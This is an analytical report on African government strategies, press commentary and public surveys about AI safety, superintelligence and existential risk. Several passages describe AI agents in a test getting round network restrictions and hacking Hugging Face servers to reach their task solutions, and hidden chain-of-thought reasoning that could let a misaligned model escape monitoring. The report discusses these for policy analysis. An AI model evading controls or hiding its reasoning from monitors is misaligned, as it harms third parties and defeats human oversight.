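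The main distinction Iluobe and Selvan draw is between proximate and structural safety. Proximate safety concerns near-term harms from systems already in use, such as election disinformation, surveillance, algorithmic bias and cybercrime. Structural safety concerns longer-term risks that may grow as AI becomes more capable. These include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic accountability and human oversight, and misalignment, in which an advanced system pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. They add that the two overlap, because disinformation can weaken democratic oversight and so help a small group gain power.

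They rated each strategy on its tone, how strongly it presents AI as a source of economic change, how prominent safety and risk are, and how specific it is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. The tone could be enthusiastic (AI is an opportunity), instrumental (AI is a development tool that needs management) or cautious (AI calls for restraint). They rated speeches and statements on tone, development and safety, and then gave each government a "posture". A Development Champion talks mainly about growth and says little about risk, a Governance Advocate puts more weight on ethics and regulation, and a Strategic Balancer combines strong ambitions for development with substantial attention to risk.

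### Agreement on growth, disagreement on safety

All fourteen strategies, including the African Union's, scored High on development. Nigeria's government links AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to become a hub for the continent. Benin and Mauritania, which have much less digital capacity, also link AI to development. In the speeches, every country scored High except Morocco, which scored Medium.

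Safety divided the governments much more. Six of the thirteen national strategies scored Low, two scored High (Nigeria and Morocco), and the other five came somewhere between. Four countries show the range in Iluobe and Selvan's ratings:

| Country | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Tone of speeches | Safety in speeches | Posture in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | Cautious | High | Governance Advocate |
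| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-High | Instrumental | Medium-High | Governance Advocate |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-High | Enthusiastic | Low | Development Champion |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Enthusiastic | Low | Development Champion |

Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire each take a consistent position, but their positions are opposed. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that Morocco has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI. However, they quote no Moroccan document, so it is unclear whether the government is worried about superintelligence or about something more familiar, such as privacy.

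Ethiopia's strategy gives safety about as much room as Kenya's, but its leaders hardly mention the subject in their speeches. Of the nine countries with ratings for both strategy and speeches, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda also score lower on safety in their speeches, though the gap is smaller than Ethiopia's. Only South Africa scores higher in its speeches. One likely reason is the audience, since a minister at an investment conference has a strong incentive to talk about growth and leave the risks to the officials who write the strategy.

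Iluobe and Selvan found that when governments do discuss safety, they overwhelmingly mean immediate harms, particularly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Power concentration, democratic erosion, technological dependency and the risks of more capable frontier systems "receive little attention".

### How far the ratings can be trusted

The finding about development is hard to doubt, because it holds for every strategy and nearly every set of speeches. The finding about structural safety is weaker, because both sets of ratings have a single column for safety, so a rule about personal data would count the same as a plan for a machine that escapes control. Iluobe and Selvan also do not report how many of the documents mention any structural risk. They first write that it receives "little attention", but in their conclusion it receives "no attention at all", at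 least in the strategies.

Their own account of Kenya suggests that this claim is too strong. They report that Kenya's strategy identifies data colonialism, platform power and lost jobs as problems for government. Platform power closely resembles the concentration of power in a few companies, which they define as a structural risk. Kenya's government has therefore raised at least one such risk, if only briefly.

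The sample is also small, with thirty-five documents from eleven bodies, or about three each, so one unusual speech could change a country's rating. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language and translation problems, which could distort the results for governments that work mainly in French or Arabic. They don't explain what separates a High rating from a Medium one, and they report no check on whether a second reader would have given the same codes. The rating for institutional detail barely distinguishes the strategies, because thirteen of the fourteen scored "Substantive".

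Iluobe and Selvan are open about two larger limits. Strategy documents often contain visionary language that goes beyond what a government can carry out, so a high rating for safety may describe an aspiration and not a working inspectorate. Most African states also have no AI strategy at all, which means that the study covers the most engaged governments. (The authors have a view of their own. They want governments to take structural risks more seriously, and they credit conversations at an effective altruism conference with some of their thinking.)

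### "Future planetary and existential risks"

The African Union's strategy is the closest thing to a common African position, since the Union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra in July 2024. Its subtitle is "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". Most of its fifteen areas for action between 2025 and 2030 are about using AI or building the skills, data and infrastructure for it.

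Its one reference to existential risk comes near the end, in a section on global governance. There the Union recommends that its Commission lead Africa's participation in international debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It doesn't define these risks, estimate their likelihood or propose a policy on them. AGI and superintelligence do not appear in its list of risks or in its section on safety. The Union evidently knows that others are discussing extinction and wants African governments to take part, but it neither endorses nor dismisses the warning.

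On loss of control, the strategy cites Resolution 473, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2021. The resolution calls on member states to maintain human control over AI and to make this a principle of human rights law. Although this resembles the concerns of Good and Bostrom, a human rights body has more immediate reasons to want human control, since somebody must answer for what a police camera or an armed drone does. The resolution is addressed to African states, but the companies building the most capable systems are mostly outside Africa.

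The Union begins its discussion of safety by calling a system safe when "non-authorised and maleficent actors cannot access" it and its operators find and contain any breach. By this definition, a machine that nobody had hacked would count as safe even if it pursued the wrong goal. The discussion then covers disinformation, abuse of women and girls, illegal surveillance and the use of AI in critical infrastructure, and includes a list of threats taken from a British government paper. It comes closest to describing a catastrophe in a passage on war, where an AI system with no goals of its own might wrongly predict an attack. The government relying on it would prepare for war, its rival would respond in kind, and each side's preparations would then seem to confirm the other's fears.

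The Union also uses the phrase "structural risks", but means different things by it than Iluobe and Selvan do. Its examples are gender inequality, job losses, unequal access to AI and threats to intellectual property. Elsewhere the Union warns that foreign AI may undermine national sovereignty and that a handful of companies now hold most of the data on Africa's population. Both warnings concern dependence and concentrated power, so Iluobe and Selvan's claim of "no attention at all" does not fit the Union either. The strategy does not discuss how a very capable system might escape its makers' control.

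Some of the Union's proposals could still help if that danger is real. It wants African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI, as well as an annual conference and a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. It also proposes a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. People worried about superintelligence ask for much the same kind of review before anyone builds a large system. But the board would see only projects that researchers submitted, and a laboratory in California would have no obvious reason to apply.

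### Eleven countries out of forty-one

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries that several of the same researchers compiled. Africa had the lowest average score of any region on "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability", one of the index's nineteen subjects. The researchers looked for evidence of government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state actors, and found evidence of at least one of these in 11 of the 41 African countries (26.8%).

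A country could be among the eleven because of work outside government, even if its ministries had done nothing, so the percentage is not a count of governments. The threshold for activity was also low. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, and part of that evidence is a passage in its Digital Masterplan about the need for a future AI strategy. On the other hand, the index may have missed some activity, and it dates from 2024. Nine of the thirteen countries in Iluobe and Selvan's study were not on the African Union's 2024 list of states with a separate AI strategy.

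The index also has little bearing on superintelligence. Its heading covers any effort to make AI work dependably, such as checking that a diagnostic tool gives correct results. Segun and colleagues define AI safety broadly enough to include existential risks, but a country could score well on the index without considering them. They describe one form of caution in Morocco, where the National Human Rights Council published a report on AI and digital citizenship. The report promotes "Human Rights by Design", meaning that developers should build protection for citizens into a system from the start.

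Kenya's masterplan contains a demand with wider implications. Before AI comes into broad use, it should operate safely and securely, in a controlled, well-defined and well-understood manner. Developers of frontier AI would struggle to meet that standard, because they do not fully understand how their own models reach their answers. If Kenya applied it strictly, it would have to refuse many of the systems its citizens already use, so the passage probably expresses a hope. Kenya has nonetheless sent its technology envoy to the international network of AI safety institutes, and Iluobe and Selvan say that it is the only African country taking part. (They cite the membership without naming Kenya, but Segun and colleagues do.)

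Nigeria's national strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into explicit categories, which helps explain its High rating. Iluobe and Selvan do not report whether Nigeria's or Kenya's strategy mentions AGI, loss of control or extinction. A government with a procedure for rating risks could at least add new ones fairly easily.

### A policy with invented sources

South Africa, where the Presidential Commission had studied the 4IR, still has no national AI policy. The communications department published a framework in August 2024 as a "first step", according to TechCentral's *Cabinet approves draft AI policy for public comment* (2026). Segun and colleagues write that the framework's provisional section on safety and security called for strong cybersecurity and ways to identify and reduce AI's risks.

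Ministers approved a full draft in the spring of 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Two of its six pillars concerned skills and jobs. The others covered responsible governance, ethical and inclusive AI, culture and international integration, and "human-centred deployment". Officials described the approach as "middle of the road", less strict than European law, which they feared could stifle innovation. News Ghana's *South Africa Opens Draft AI Policy for Public Comment* (2026) adds that existing regulators would share oversight of AI, with none in overall charge. The draft also included a principle of fairness between generations, which SAnews explained as putting the well-being of current and future generations first. This principle applies just as well to debt or climate change as to existential risk, though writers on existential risk often appeal to future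 generations.

The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft sixteen days after publication because its reference list contained sources that did not exist. TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* reports that at least six of the 67 references were fictitious, and says the most plausible explanation is that an AI tool invented them and nobody checked. Malatsi said the failure had damaged the draft's credibility and was "not a mere technical issue". SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy.

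In this episode, unreliable AI apparently misled the officials who were drafting rules for it. This is an example of near-term harm within government, and it supports Iluobe and Selvan's warning that a state may lack the capacity to act on the safety language in its policies.

The draft proposed a National AI Safety Institute, one of seven new bodies. A year earlier, Segun and colleagues had found no AI safety institute anywhere in Africa. But in July Jeanette Morwane, the official managing the policy, told TechCentral that the government was reconsidering all seven. Khusela Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee on communications, preferred to strengthen existing regulators. Morwane promised a light-touch policy that would let each sector write its own AI strategy. That could work for banks and hospitals, which have their own regulators, but the dangers of a general-purpose frontier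 model are not confined to one sector.

By late October 2026 the timetable had slipped again. According to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, the drafting team must give the minister a new version by 30 November, and the Cabinet should receive it by March 2027, before public comment opens. Officials are now discussing control over computing and data, and language models for South Africa's official languages, the news site iAfrica reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Morwane presented a slide warning that "regional peers are moving faster on AI implementation" and citing a national language model that Egypt launched this year. The fear of falling behind, common in the 4IR debate, now includes falling behind other African countries.

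### What AI can and cannot leapfrog

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed that fear in 2026 when he said that "our slumber" worried him more than AI. Iluobe and Selvan open their essay with the remark. Abiy ranked a poor country's failure to act as a greater danger than AI, much as Marwala did in his 2023 lecture. The remark alone does not deny that AI is dangerous.

The usual argument for acting quickly is that African countries can leapfrog, or skip, older stages of technology. The usual example is the mobile phone, which spread in African countries that had never run a telephone line to every home. Iluobe and Selvan see some evidence that AI could allow similar leaps in healthcare, farming and financial services. They also quote a speech in which the Nigerian banker Tony Elumelu said that Africa should not even discuss AI while it lacks widespread access to electricity.

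The comparison with phones is only partly right, because mobile networks spread by removing the need for expensive wires, while AI still needs electricity and an internet connection. The African Union reports that power cuts are common in most African countries, that only 40% of Africans used the internet in 2023, and that existing data centres meet about a tenth of the continent's demand.

AI might help a country make up for a shortage of trained people. A farmer with a phone could ask a program to identify a crop disease in a district that has no agricultural adviser, and a data centre abroad could do the computing. This is a real benefit and needs little new infrastructure, but it also deepens the country's dependence on foreign companies, a risk the African Union warns about.

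The expected gains are uncertain as well. The African Union says that evidence about AI's social and economic impact on Africa "is lacking". The consultancy McKinsey estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. The Union assumes that Africa would capture 5% of this, or $110 billion to $220 billion, but gives no reason for choosing that share.

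Iluobe and Selvan worry that leapfrogging leaves governments blind to serious risks, because decisions made now about infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse. That is a strong reason to read contracts carefully before signing them, but a weaker reason for an African ministry to study misalignment, since a different data storage contract in Addis Ababa would not change how a frontier laboratory trains its models.

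### Why the larger dangers get less attention

The most obvious explanation is that governments short of teachers, clinics and power stations may see AI safety as a luxury that can wait until they have met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this, but answer that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived, so nobody can put them off as distant problems. Their answer is convincing for proximate harms, which these governments already discuss. It is a weaker argument against a poor country postponing work on structural harms, although Iluobe and Selvan argue that technological dependence is also building up now.

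The ratings do not clearly show that richer countries pay more attention to safety, as we would expect if safety were simply a luxury. Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire are richer per person than Ethiopia and Rwanda, but their strategies scored Low on safety while the other two scored Medium-High. Thirteen countries are too few to settle the matter, but wealth is unlikely to fully explain the differences.

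The visibility of harms explains more, because it accounts for the split between near-term and longer-term risks. Disinformation and data theft have identifiable victims, and officials can deal with them under familiar kinds of law. Both can also harm politicians personally. During Kenya's 2022 election campaign, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped to inflame ethnic tensions, and OpenAI later reported an attempt to use its models to influence Ghana's presidential election. Nobody can point to a victim of superintelligence, so a minister who wanted to act on it would struggle to say what a new law should forbid.

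Iluobe and Selvan also suspect large technology firms of steering governments towards adoption. They cite research by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, which found that such firms influence what policymakers prioritise. The firms have money at stake in Africa. Segun and colleagues mention a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and its partner G42, and Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres. But Kenya's government still rates among the more safety-minded despite the Microsoft project. Iluobe and Selvan do not trace any of the 35 statements to a company's influence, so their explanation is plausible but largely untested.

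Another, simpler reason is that African governments have little control over how advanced AI is developed. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and Iluobe and Selvan say that national parliaments cannot govern structural safety alone. A minister writing a five-year plan can fund schools or data centres, but can do little about a laboratory in another country except through diplomacy. This may be why the African Union's only reference to existential risk is among its recommendations on international talks.

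African governments may not be unusual in saying nothing about extinction. The Union counted 67 countries worldwide that wrote AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, and it describes these strategies as largely about business, competitiveness, research and skills. Iluobe and Selvan say that Africa is not unique in putting adoption before governance, but they rated only African governments. Their study therefore cannot show how much of the pattern comes from African circumstances and how much is typical of national AI strategies.

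## How do the African press and public talk about superintelligence, and how does that compare with Western debate?

African newspapers and news sites discuss superintelligence far more openly than African governments do, and their contributors disagree about it as sharply as Americans do. Some repeat the Western warning that machines could escape human control. Others expect advanced AI to take jobs and leave Africans with no say in the matter, and a few think the subject is hype that benefits the companies selling AI. South Africans write much of this commentary, at least in English, so it is a poor guide to what people read in Dakar or Cairo. Pollsters have asked Africans how they feel about AI in general but have rarely asked about the risk of human extinction.

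### Jobs, consent and cobalt

Early in 2026, African writers who mentioned AGI mostly discussed its predicted economic effects. Mbali Hlophe, an African National Congress politician who chairs the e-government committee of Gauteng's provincial legislature, gave the fullest account in the Daily Maverick in March. She argued that if AGI systems can do people's work at very low cost, human labour could lose much of its value and wealth would concentrate among the machines' owners. With South African unemployment already so high, she called this "an approaching crisis".

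Hlophe worries about exclusion as much as about jobs. She recalls the Natives Land Act of 1913, which forced Black South Africans off their land and into mines that made a few people rich. She sees the same pattern in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where miners, some of them children, dig cobalt by hand for AI hardware. Marwala's answer to lost work was retraining, but Hlophe wants bargaining power. She proposes an "AGI preparedness summit" for the continent and wants African governments to sell cobalt, platinum, lithium and graphite only to buyers who meet international AI safety standards and share technology.

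Hlophe's condition on minerals is unusual because it would give African governments some hold over laboratories they cannot regulate. But the producing countries would have to act together. She probably also exaggerates when she writes that the AI supply chain would collapse without them, since buyers have stockpiles and other suppliers, and far more cobalt goes into batteries than into chips.

In the same month, Lavina Ramkissoon, an ambassador for the African Union, told a financial regulator's conference in South Africa that AGI would unfold without people really knowing it. *Africa faces AI tipping point as superintelligence looms* (Malinga, 2026) reports that she expected one or two signs, and then "all of a sudden, we're going to wake up" to superintelligence. She also asked how much control people were willing to give away. Her forecast is as sudden as Good's, but her practical advice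 was much more modest. She recommended connecting the continent's fragmented financial and digital systems and holding off on large data centres that Africa does not yet need.

The South African columnist Peter Bruce (2026) was more frightened. In his column *In bits and bytes, the next invaders are coming*, he predicted that American and Chinese models would hack each other, acquire the human impulse to survive, become conscious and begin to evolve on their own. He also wrote that experts agree AGI will arrive by 2030, but they do not agree on this. His scenario assumes more than it needs to, since Bostrom's pi machine would protect itself without consciousness or a human impulse.

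Bruce's column begins with invaders but ends close to the usual argument for catching up. He wanted the government to invest. He pointed out that South Africa's most powerful computer runs at one petaflop, or a thousand trillion calculations a second, compared with 3.5 petaflops for a Moroccan machine and 1,809 for one in the United States. He complained that the state had ignored the 4IR while spending heavily on steel and the electricity company.

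The most original argument of these months was about consent. In February, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) took up a claim by the American technology critic Tristan Harris that the heads of the top AI laboratories see an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that all of humanity dies. Harris asked whether anybody had consulted the other eight billion people. The column added that nobody had held a referendum, and that past emperors had no comparable reach, since a Roman emperor could not influence what a merchant in China thought. Harris's figures are second-hand and may be wrong, but even a 1% chance of extinction is a great deal to impose on people who never agreed to it.

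### After the break-in

In July 2026, writers on all sides of the debate had a real incident to argue about. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI between 9 and 13 July, AI agents broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are systems that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. Anthropic also reported security incidents during tests of its own models.

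A Liberian opinion writer responded by calling for a "Global AI Cop" in an article that allAfrica carried in September. The writer thought Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning that full AI could end the human race now sounded like the evening news. The writer explained that the break-in meant only that agents with tools, access and goals can behave unpredictably, not that AI had become "evil". This is close to Bostrom's argument that a machine could be dangerous without malice.

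The cop would be an international authority that sets minimum standards for frontier models, requires independent tests and investigates serious failures. None of Washington, Silicon Valley, Beijing or Brussels would control it, and Africa would have a seat. The writer compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency but admits that the analogy is imperfect. Inspectors can measure uranium much more easily than they can judge what a model will do. The authority would also need the countries building the models to join. *Of agents and agency* (2026), by two Stellenbosch University writers in Daily Maverick, reports that the major AI powers did not sign a declaration on keeping AI under human control that 22 countries, including South Africa, issued in late September.

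All the authorities the Liberian writer cites on the danger, from Hawking to Geoffrey Hinton, made their careers in the West. The writer's own contribution is the demand that developing countries help run the police force.

Dino Galetti's *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (2026) gave South African readers a more technical warning. Some models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can read these for signs of misbehaviour. In July 2025, 41 researchers from American companies and security institutes described this as a valuable but fragile safeguard. Galetti believes that OpenAI's new Astra models weaken it, because they appear to pass interim results through the network several times before producing any readable text. A misaligned model could then use the hidden steps to plant copies of itself on other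 people's computers.

Galetti suspects that OpenAI would rather not see the reasoning, since a company that sees no misbehaviour has nothing to disclose to investors before it sells shares. He concedes that he is speculating, but his technical worry does not depend on this suspicion, because hidden reasoning would be hard to check even if everyone at OpenAI meant well. He addresses his appeal to the United States and China, and an American newspaper could have printed it almost unchanged.

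The Stellenbosch writers drew a lesson more specific to Africa from the same break-in. If AI systems can get around technical controls, they argue, it matters who can audit, update or withdraw them, and African institutions can do little of this with the foreign systems they use. They want governments to ask what technology Africa can "responsibly develop, adapt, operate, sustain and govern" rather than what it can buy. They also distrust the American calls for a slowdown, because leaders of the same companies had supported President Trump's order removing barriers to AI development.

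Local control would help a hospital or ministry switch off its own faulty system. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because Hugging Face was not running the agents that attacked it. An African bank could also be attacked by agents it does not run, however carefully it chose its own software.

*Artificial Intelligence has potential to improve or destroy our future*, an opinion piece in Kenya's The Standard, also raises the alarm about AI. It answers the complaint that machine takeovers belong in films by pointing out that films had also predicted a global pandemic. It calls for more research on aligning AI with human values and for treaties against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

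Some of the strongest warnings on African sites come from elsewhere. The South African site TechCentral took *There are no adults in the room* (2026) from a news agency. The article covers researchers who left Anthropic and Google DeepMind with warnings that AI could kill everyone this decade. *Humankind Is Already Losing Control Of AI. We Need A Plan* (Gold, 2026), published on the portal africa.com, carries a CNN correspondent's byline and cites a survey of American adults as evidence of public unease.

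By 24 September, AI's threat to humanity seemed an ordinary enough topic for a feature in TechCabal, a Nigerian technology publication. In *Could AI threaten humanity?*, Adoyi (2026) asked eight Africans whether AI might become a threat "potentially even to the point of killing us all".

The break-in changed the evidence that writers used. Hlophe and Bruce had relied on forecasts and quotations from famous scientists, while the Liberian writer, Galetti and the Stellenbosch pair could describe a real event. It is harder to say how much of the September coverage the break-in caused, because Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month with a public warning of extinction, and his resignation also made news in Africa.

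### "Nothing went rogue"

Rennie Naidoo, a professor of information systems at the University of the Witwatersrand, thinks the agents prove nothing about superintelligence, and he distrusts the word itself. In ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, part of which Wits University republished on 10 November 2026, he asks whether intelligence means speed, recall, reasoning, understanding or sound judgement. He objects that "superintelligence" combines these into one property that can simply increase. He also doubts that the model alone explains its performance, which depends on data centres, electricity, human evaluators and people who correct its errors.

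This is a weak point, since Chalmers only assumed that intelligence comes in comparable amounts. But a machine could be dangerous without having more of a single quantity called intelligence. Exceptional skill at planning, programming and persuasion might be enough, even if it had poor judgement in other matters.

Naidoo compares warnings about superintelligence to the Y2K scare, when many people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000. He argues that talk of apocalypse made a repairable engineering problem seem beyond human control. But the example also partly supports the warnings. As he acknowledges, the repairs took a lot of testing and coordination, and engineers did that work because somebody had warned them in time. They also knew what fault they had to fix, whereas nobody yet has a list of the faults that would make a superintelligence dangerous.

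He is more persuasive about blame. He writes that people who say an AI system has "gone rogue" turn a failure of design or oversight into a story about a machine acting on its own, although people gave the system its permissions and access. He wants investigators to look for exposed credentials and poor supervision, and regulators to require independent tests and incident reports. The Liberian writer wants a global authority to have much the same powers, so the two could support the same law even if they never agree on whether superintelligence is coming.

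In September, Africa Is a Country, an online magazine of politics and culture, published a harsher attack, Richard Seymour's *The extinction pitch* (2026). Seymour comes from Northern Ireland and lives in London, and the companies he attacks are American, so the article is evidence of what the magazine's editors think worth printing but weak evidence of African opinion. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He was responding to Coxon and to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% in the next decade. Seymour accepts that both men are sincere but observes that such claims have not hurt the companies' valuations, citing a figure of $965 billion for Anthropic.

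Seymour's main argument is that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He describes it as a fixed function that runs whenever somebody uses it, and says researchers who speak of its goals are describing a regular pattern in its output. Bostrom's scenario depends on goals that actually cause behaviour and produce further goals, such as self-preservation. Seymour thinks the warnings persuade people by shifting from the first, harmless meaning of "goals" to the second, alarming one.

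That is a better objection than the usual complaint that machines are not conscious, but his own account of the break-in counts against it. He writes that the models inferred that a Hugging Face server held the solutions to their tasks, then worked out how to get round their network restrictions and hack it. One aim had led to another, whatever we call such aims. Seymour replies that the models followed their instructions and that "nothing went rogue". They did have instructions to practise hacking, but OpenAI itself, as the Stellenbosch writers report, described their actions as misaligned with the human goals of their tasks. The episode shows that an instruction can lead a system to take a harmful step that its makers did not want, though it does not show that a model would try to survive, let alone kill anyone.

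The magazine's editors introduce the article by claiming that extinction warnings distract from the real damage AI is already doing. This is a separate claim about what people pay attention to, so an argument about thermostats cannot show whether it is true.

### Other stories about AI

*Africa Is a Country* rarely covers extinction. Its *AI* page lists fourteen articles from April 2021 to September 2026, and only Seymour's mentions extinction in the headline or summary. The others cover subjects including electricity deals, Congolese minerals, warfare and the teaching of writing.

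Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (Africa Is Country, July 2026) describes the stories that writers and officials tell instead. In the "renaissance" story, a capable state uses AI to leapfrog into prosperity. In the vulnerability story, Africans face surveillance and bias with few safeguards. In the anti-colonial story, outsiders take data, minerals and cheap labour. The sovereignty story is about who controls the infrastructure and the rules. Another story presents Africa as a source of moral ideas such as ubuntu, a southern African ethic which holds that a person is a person through other people.

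Nyamnjoh and Timcke think each story hides something. People who talk of renaissance overlook debt and unequal ownership, while talk of vulnerability makes Africans seem only in need of protection. The anti-colonial story can leave too little room for African choices. A government can declare its sovereignty while still renting computing from foreign companies. The main danger in these stories is never a machine that nobody controls, which helps explain why the Stellenbosch writers could start with runaway agents and finish with data centres.

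In a Nigerian newspaper article, *Africa Must Not Become a Raw Exporter of Human Intelligence*, Sola Adebawo (2026) makes the anti-colonial argument in its simplest form: Africa once exported ore and bought back finished goods, and it may now export data and buy back AI. The continent has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity.

A senior state attorney at Rwanda's Ministry of Justice, writing in The New Times, responds more directly to the warnings of Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and asks who the "we" is when experts discuss "our" future. The attorney imagines a West African family seeking a loan for a funeral. Software trained on Western financial habits might classify the expense as irresponsible and deny the loan. The attorney wants people to confront such cases before the question of humanity's future, but also wants the Global South to join the wider debate now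 rather than wait until it is "ready".

The word "singularity" does not always carry its frightening meaning. Marwala used it in 2023 to defend the idea of a new industrial revolution, and a two-day event in Johannesburg in October 2026 was called the Singularity Summit South Africa. Speakers there discussed autonomous agents, locally controlled AI, a possible investment bubble and a long-term "job apocalypse", according to Banda (2026), in *Who gets to shape Africa's AI future?*, a sponsored article in the Mail & Guardian.

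### What the surveys measure

In September the broadcaster Africanews asked a handful of people in Cape Town and Nairobi about AI. *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that Natheera Berdien, who trains call centre workers, expected AI to take everyone's job because it would control everything. Scholars tend to separate unemployment from loss of control, but Berdien treated them as one fear. Ben Kalambo, a model, thought AI was unsafe and could cause problems within five to ten years. In *Kenyans weigh AI's promise and risks as technology transforms jobs* (2026), a computer science student said he was scared for his future profession, and the head of a security firm warned about fraud using deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images).

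Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, is the best source of representative survey data. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. In Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, it interviewed people face to face, so the survey could include people who never go online.

Pew asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited, according to The Living Library. Brazil, like the United States, was among the most worried countries, with about half of adults mainly concerned. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that India was among the least worried, at 19%. The question does not mention superintelligence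 or extinction, so the "concerned" group could include people who fear fake phone calls as well as people who fear the end of humanity.

Only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians surveyed had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France, according to Futurism. Pew Research Center found that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it, so opinion in Kenya may change as AI becomes more familiar.

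GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) used stronger wording than Pew's survey and covers a younger group. It gives the share of Generation Z, people born roughly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, who called the dangers of AI "very serious" in 2025: 40% in India and the United States, 39% in South Africa, 34% in Kenya, 30% in Britain, 28% in Nigeria, 25% in Egypt, 23% in Brazil and 20% in Morocco. The African countries differ widely, with South Africa one point below the United States but 19 points above Morocco. Indians are among the least concerned in Pew's survey but among the most worried in GlobeScan's, while Brazilians rank high in Pew's and fairly low in GlobeScan's. Because the surveys asked different questions of different age groups, neither alone can show that a country is relaxed or afraid.

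Other surveys have a narrower reach than their headlines suggest:

- The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria and South Africa. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports, but this is a combined figure for all 15.
- Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults each in Nigeria and South Africa for Google, entirely online, so it missed everyone without internet access.
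- A 2026 survey of young people in ten countries, eight of them African, found that nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, according to Stuff.
- More than 80% of employees in India, Nigeria and Egypt used AI at work fairly regularly in 2025, Stanford HAI reports. It is hard to square this with the 14% of Indian adults who had heard a lot about AI, unless the employees in the sample were very different from the population as a whole.

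Surveys have almost never asked Africans whether AI could cause human extinction. *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a Ready Research database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, has two groups of questions on the subject, which together cover at most three countries. Average agreement was 54% in one group and 28% in the other, which suggests that wording strongly affects the answers. Better evidence on general attitudes to AI may come soon, because Gallup has added AI questions to its 2026 World Poll of more than 140 countries. Its researchers are still checking whether people who do not use AI can give meaningful answers.

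### African and Western debate on four points

Neither the African nor the Western debate has a single position. In the West, MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR disagree about almost everything, and sceptics attack warnings about superintelligence, as they do in Africa. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, by an American writer in Persuasion, rejects a call for a treaty to ban superintelligence and argues that AI is likelier to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by speeding up vaccines. The table shows what each debate usually emphasises.

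| | African writers | Western writers |
|---|---|---|
| What they expect AI to do | Replace workers, help countries leapfrog, and shift wealth towards its owners | Speed up science and business and, for those who warn of superintelligence, design its own successors |
| What they count as the danger | Lost jobs, exclusion, extraction and dependence, with loss of control a growing theme in 2026 | Loss of control and extinction for one camp, stagnation for another, present harm for a third |
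| Who they think should act | National governments, the African Union, or a world body with African members | AI companies, the American government, and the United States and China by agreement |
| Over what time | Now for extraction and bias, and between 2030 and "within a generation" for AGI | Now for present harm, and often within a decade for superintelligence |

The two columns differ least on when AGI will arrive. Bruce expects it by 2030, and Kalambo's estimate of five to ten years is close to Hubinger's of a decade. African writers who take AGI seriously generally do not treat it as a distant problem.

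African and Western debates differ most on who should act. Western authors who fear superintelligence can address the people who might stop building it, or the governments that could make them stop. Most African authors are writing for governments without that power, so they ask for a seat on a new authority, conditions on mineral sales or computers of their own. Trust is also part of the difference. The National (2025), citing a Pew survey, reports that people in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria are more likely to trust China than the United States to regulate AI. A plan that relies on Washington to restrain the laboratories would therefore be harder to win support for in all three countries.

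## Does talk of extinction distract from harms already happening?

Critics of the existential-risk narrative often say it distracts from the damage AI is already doing, as the magazine editors who published Seymour's attack did. The best experiments so far do not support this claim as it applies to public opinion, but they covered only Americans and Britons. There is less evidence about the effect on research money and regulation. The critics' best example is an international summit that Britain hosted in 2023.

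### Attention, money and law

"Distraction" could mean that existing harms lose public attention, research money or room on the regulatory agenda, and each loss would leave different evidence.

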